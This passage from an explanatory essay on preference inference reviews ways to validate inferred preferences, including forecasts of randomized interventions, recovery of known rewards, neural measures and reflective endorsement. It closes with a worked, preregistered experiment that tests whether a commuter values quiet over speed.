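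This is much better evidence than a fit to past choices. A model that only summarized what families had done would have had no reason to predict any change, and the forecast could easily have been wrong. But it doesn't confirm every part of the model, because errors that partly cancel out in one forecast can add up in another. Working girls' wages were 28% higher in the model than in the data, even though Todd and Wolpin relied on wages to predict the subsidy's effect. They also had to assume that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of the child's wages. Other economists let the two differ, using data from after the program began, and found that the grant affected enrollment much more than an equal cut in wages did.

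Todd and Wolpin then simulated programs that nobody had tried. In one simulation, they removed the subsidy for the lower grades and raised it for the higher ones at the same total cost, which increased the gain in years of schooling by about a quarter. The experiment supports this forecast only indirectly. Todd and Wolpin also warn that a national program would take many children out of work, which would raise wages for the children who kept working and weaken the effect.

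Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) carried out a similar test for serialized fiction in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*. They fitted their model to 15 months of reading and payment records and found two main groups of readers, those who pay to read on at once and those who wait for free access. Rawat and Rust report that the model, fitted to a control group, accurately predicted how a treatment group changed its behavior. Such evidence would be strongest if the treatment differed greatly from anything the control readers had experienced. It also supports claims about groups more than claims about one reader, since individual errors can average out.

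### Recovering a reward that the experimenter knows

None of these tests compares an inferred reward function with the true one, because nobody knows a Mexican parent's true reward function. In a simulation, researchers can make this comparison because they write the reward function themselves, hide it from the method and check the method's answer against it.

Fu and colleagues tested learned rewards in small artificial worlds with 16 states and four actions, where the outcomes of actions were random. The agent earned 1 for any action in one state and 0 everywhere else. When they limited the method to rewards that depended only on the state, it recovered the true reward, apart from a constant. When they let the reward depend on the action as well, it returned a different reward that mixed the true one with the value of what came next. They then changed where the actions led. An agent trained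 on the first learned reward did as well as one trained on the true reward, while an agent trained on the second did only slightly better than one acting at random.

A test like this can show that a method returns the right answers when all its assumptions hold, but not that the assumptions hold for people. The simulated demonstrator chose as the method assumed, and the successful version also assumed, correctly, that actions didn't matter. A harder and more useful test would simulate people with biases the method leaves out and count how often the method confidently reports the wrong preference.

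Experimenters can also give people a known reward function to follow. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people how to score a driving game, so they could check the rewards learned from people's answers against the scoring rule. This kind of test includes real human mistakes, but a taught scoring rule is simpler than most of what people want, and participants may also care about finishing early or having fun. Passing the test is some reason to trust a method on real preferences, but its conclusions about any particular person still need separate evidence.

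### Self-reports and brain recordings

An independent measure, such as a self-report, can distinguish between explanations that behavior in one setting can't. For example, the café visitor's choices can't show whether they love walking, but their saying that the walk is dull would be evidence that they don't. Self-reports and choice models have different errors, so agreement between them is hard to explain unless both measure something real. Disagreement, such as that between Frey and colleagues' lottery tasks and questionnaires, is also informative.

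Inverse rational control, a method from neuroscience, uses brain activity as the independent measure. Zhengwei Wu, Xaq Pitkow and colleagues described it in 2020. They assume that an animal acts sensibly given its own picture of the world, which may be wrong, and proceed in three steps:

1. From the animal's actions, they infer the combination of beliefs and rewards that makes those actions most probable.
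2. They use this to calculate what the animal should believe at each moment, such as how likely it is that a box now contains food.
3. They look for a pattern of neural activity that follows this calculated belief, and check whether the pattern changes over time as the inferred beliefs should.

The third step helps rule out the possibility that the beliefs are just a convenient summary of the actions. In the 2020 paper, the researchers simulated both the foraging animals and their neurons, so they could confirm that the method recovered the right beliefs and rewards. In related work published in 2024, Neda Shahidi, Pitkow and colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that moved freely between sources of food. Task-related neural activity predicted the monkeys' next choices better than the true state of the task did, as one would expect if monkeys act on their own estimates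 of that state.

Neural activity that matches an inferred belief still has rival explanations. The longer an animal waits, the more likely it is that food has arrived, so neurons that track only elapsed time would also appear to track the animal's belief about the food. An experimenter could test for this with two boxes where food arrives at different rates. After ten seconds, the chance that food has arrived might be 63% at the fast box and 33% at the slow one. Only neurons that track the belief should respond differently to the two boxes.

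Brain recordings also support claims about beliefs better than claims about preferences. Experimenters can check a belief about a box against the box's actual contents and schedule. But to identify a signal as "liking", they first have to learn how it behaves when an animal or person likes something, which they usually judge from choices or self-reports. Asking a person about the walk to the café is cheaper than scanning their brain and may be at least as informative.

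### Would the person agree?

An inferred preference can pass all these tests and still be one the person rejects. A model might correctly predict how a smoker will respond to a new tax, a new shop and a week of free nicotine gum. But the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about their desires, and that an unwilling addict does not want to act on the craving. Asking for the person's considered view helps rule out the possibility that the model has learned a compulsion or a mistake. This matters most when somebody plans to act on the person's behalf.

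In an experiment published in 2022 by the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, people first said which general rules they wanted their decisions to follow, with money at stake. They then chose between lotteries, and the experimenters showed them where their choices broke a rule they had picked. Many changed their choices to fit the rule. This suggests that their original choices were mistakes by their own standards, which the experimenters could not have learned from those choices alone.

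However, reflection can create the view it is supposed to reveal, as when people in the choice-blindness experiments came to favor faces they had rejected. People also tend to accept flattering or vague descriptions of themselves. In the 1940s the psychologist Bertram Forer gave every student in a class the same personality sketch and told them it came from their individual test results. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. A person who agrees with the description "you value quiet over speed" may be doing what Forer's students did.

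A person's endorsement of an inferred preference is much stronger evidence that the preference is real if they also keep rejecting a false description of what they want. Researchers can test this by presenting both descriptions with the best argument for each, varying the order, and asking again some weeks later. If people endorse whichever description they read first, their endorsement is not evidence of a real preference.

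Even when a person endorses a preference after reflection, some doubt remains about whether it is real. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers everything a person does, including such endorsements, so a perverse planner could also produce one that sounds sincere. To count reflection as evidence, we have to assume that people usually judge better when they are informed and calm than when they are tempted. Most people would accept this assumption, but we can't prove it from any record of behavior.

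### How the kinds of evidence compare

| Evidence | Rival explanation it helps exclude | Case | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated measurement | The choice was a fluke | Risk attitudes over six months | A habit or confound repeats too |
| Unseen choices, same setting | The model memorized its data | Google Maps routes | Equivalent rewards predict equally well |
| Changed environment | The model only copies actions | Fu and colleagues' damaged ant | Other things may change at the same time |
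| Randomized intervention | Something else caused the change | Todd and Wolpin's school subsidy | Errors may cancel out in one forecast |
| Known reward | The method fails even on its own terms | Fu and colleagues' 16-state worlds | People may not fit the assumptions |
| Independent measure | The preference is only a summary of choices | Inverse rational control | The other measure needs validating too |
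| Endorsement after reflection | The choice was a compulsion or mistake | Nielsen and Rehbeck's lotteries | Asking may create the endorsement |

### Testing whether a commuter values quiet over speed

Suppose a commuter can choose between an express train that takes 30 minutes and a slow train that takes 40. The slow train is quieter and usually has free seats. The commuter chooses it on 80% of ordinary mornings, but on 50% of mornings when the railway announces that the slow train will take 50 minutes.

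Under softmax, the slow train's advantage is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39, when it is 10 minutes slower, and 0 when it is 20 minutes slower. So 10 minutes is worth 1.39, and everything else about the slow train is worth 2.77, or 20 minutes. The record doesn't show how much of that value comes from quiet and how much from seats, because the two always come together, so it would be careless to conclude that the commuter would give up 20 minutes for quiet alone.

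Evidence could refute the claim that quiet alone is worth more than ten minutes to this commuter on the way to work. To test it, a researcher could lend the commuter noise-canceling headphones for 80 mornings and randomly choose 40 on which the cancellation works. On the other 40, the commuter wears the same headphones with the cancellation off, so any effect of wearing headphones or listening to music is the same on all 80 mornings. The commuter learns which kind of morning it is before choosing a train.

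With noise cancellation on, the express is as quiet as the slow train and still ten minutes faster. If the 20 minutes of value placed on the slow train's benefits were all for quiet, its advantage would become −1.39, and the commuter would be expected to take it on about 8 of the 40 mornings. If they were all for seats, its advantage would not change, and the commuter would be expected to take it on about 32 mornings. If quiet were worth exactly ten minutes, the expected number would be about 20 mornings.

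The researcher announces in advance that the claim is false if the commuter takes the slow train on 27 or more of these mornings, passes if they take it on 13 or fewer, and is undecided otherwise. If quiet were worth exactly ten minutes, chance would produce each of the two clear results about 2% of the time. Before looking at the choices, the researcher also has to use a small microphone inside the headphones to check that the express is as quiet as the slow train. Otherwise, a high number of slow-train mornings might only mean that the headphones were poor.

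The other kinds of evidence need their own rules:

| Step | Result that counts as failure | What has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the analysis on simulated commuters, some of whom care only about seats | It finds a taste for quiet in more than 5% of the seat-lovers | The method, which needs fixing before the study starts |
| Ask twice, a month apart and in different words, how many minutes a quiet trip is worth | The two answers fall on opposite sides of ten | The idea that the commuter has a settled view |
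| Predict 20 more ordinary mornings | The slow train on 11 or fewer | The model, even for the same setting |
| Randomize the headphones | The slow train on 27 or more of 40 mornings | The claim itself |
| Offer two buses with equal seating, the quiet one 15 minutes slower, on 30 mornings | The quiet bus on 4 or fewer | The extension of the claim to buses |
| Ask how pleasant each trip was | Express trips are no more pleasant with the cancellation on | The explanation that noise bothers the commuter |
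| Offer the inferred description and a false one, in random order, on two occasions | The commuter picks the false one, or wants to change the habit | The case for acting on the preference |

The same model gives the predictions for the ordinary mornings and the buses. It predicts that the commuter will take the slow train on about 16 of the 20 ordinary mornings, with about a 1% chance of 11 or fewer. If quiet is worth 20 minutes to the commuter, the model predicts that they will take the quiet bus on about 20 of the 30 mornings. If quiet is worth only ten minutes, it predicts about 10 mornings, with about a 1% chance of 4 or fewer.

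The failures have different consequences. If the commuter passes the headphone test but picks the fast bus, they may value quiet only on trains, perhaps because they work there. If they pass the headphone test but say they wish they took the express and got to work earlier, a route planner can still use the preference to predict their choices, but it shouldn't hide the express from them on that basis.

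The design has weak points. A commuter who guesses the purpose of the headphones may try to produce the expected result, although they lose ten minutes of their morning if they choose wrong. The eighty mornings also take about four months of work, during which the commuter's job or sleep could change. Random assignment keeps such changes from favoring one kind of morning, but if the commuter's preferences shifted, the result would average the earlier and later ones.

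Even a clear pass would apply only to one commuter's choice between existing trains. Tran and colleagues point out that forecasts for a whole network need an additional model when travelers affect one another. For example, the quiet train would no longer be quiet if a railway found the same preference in thousands of commuters and steered them all to it.
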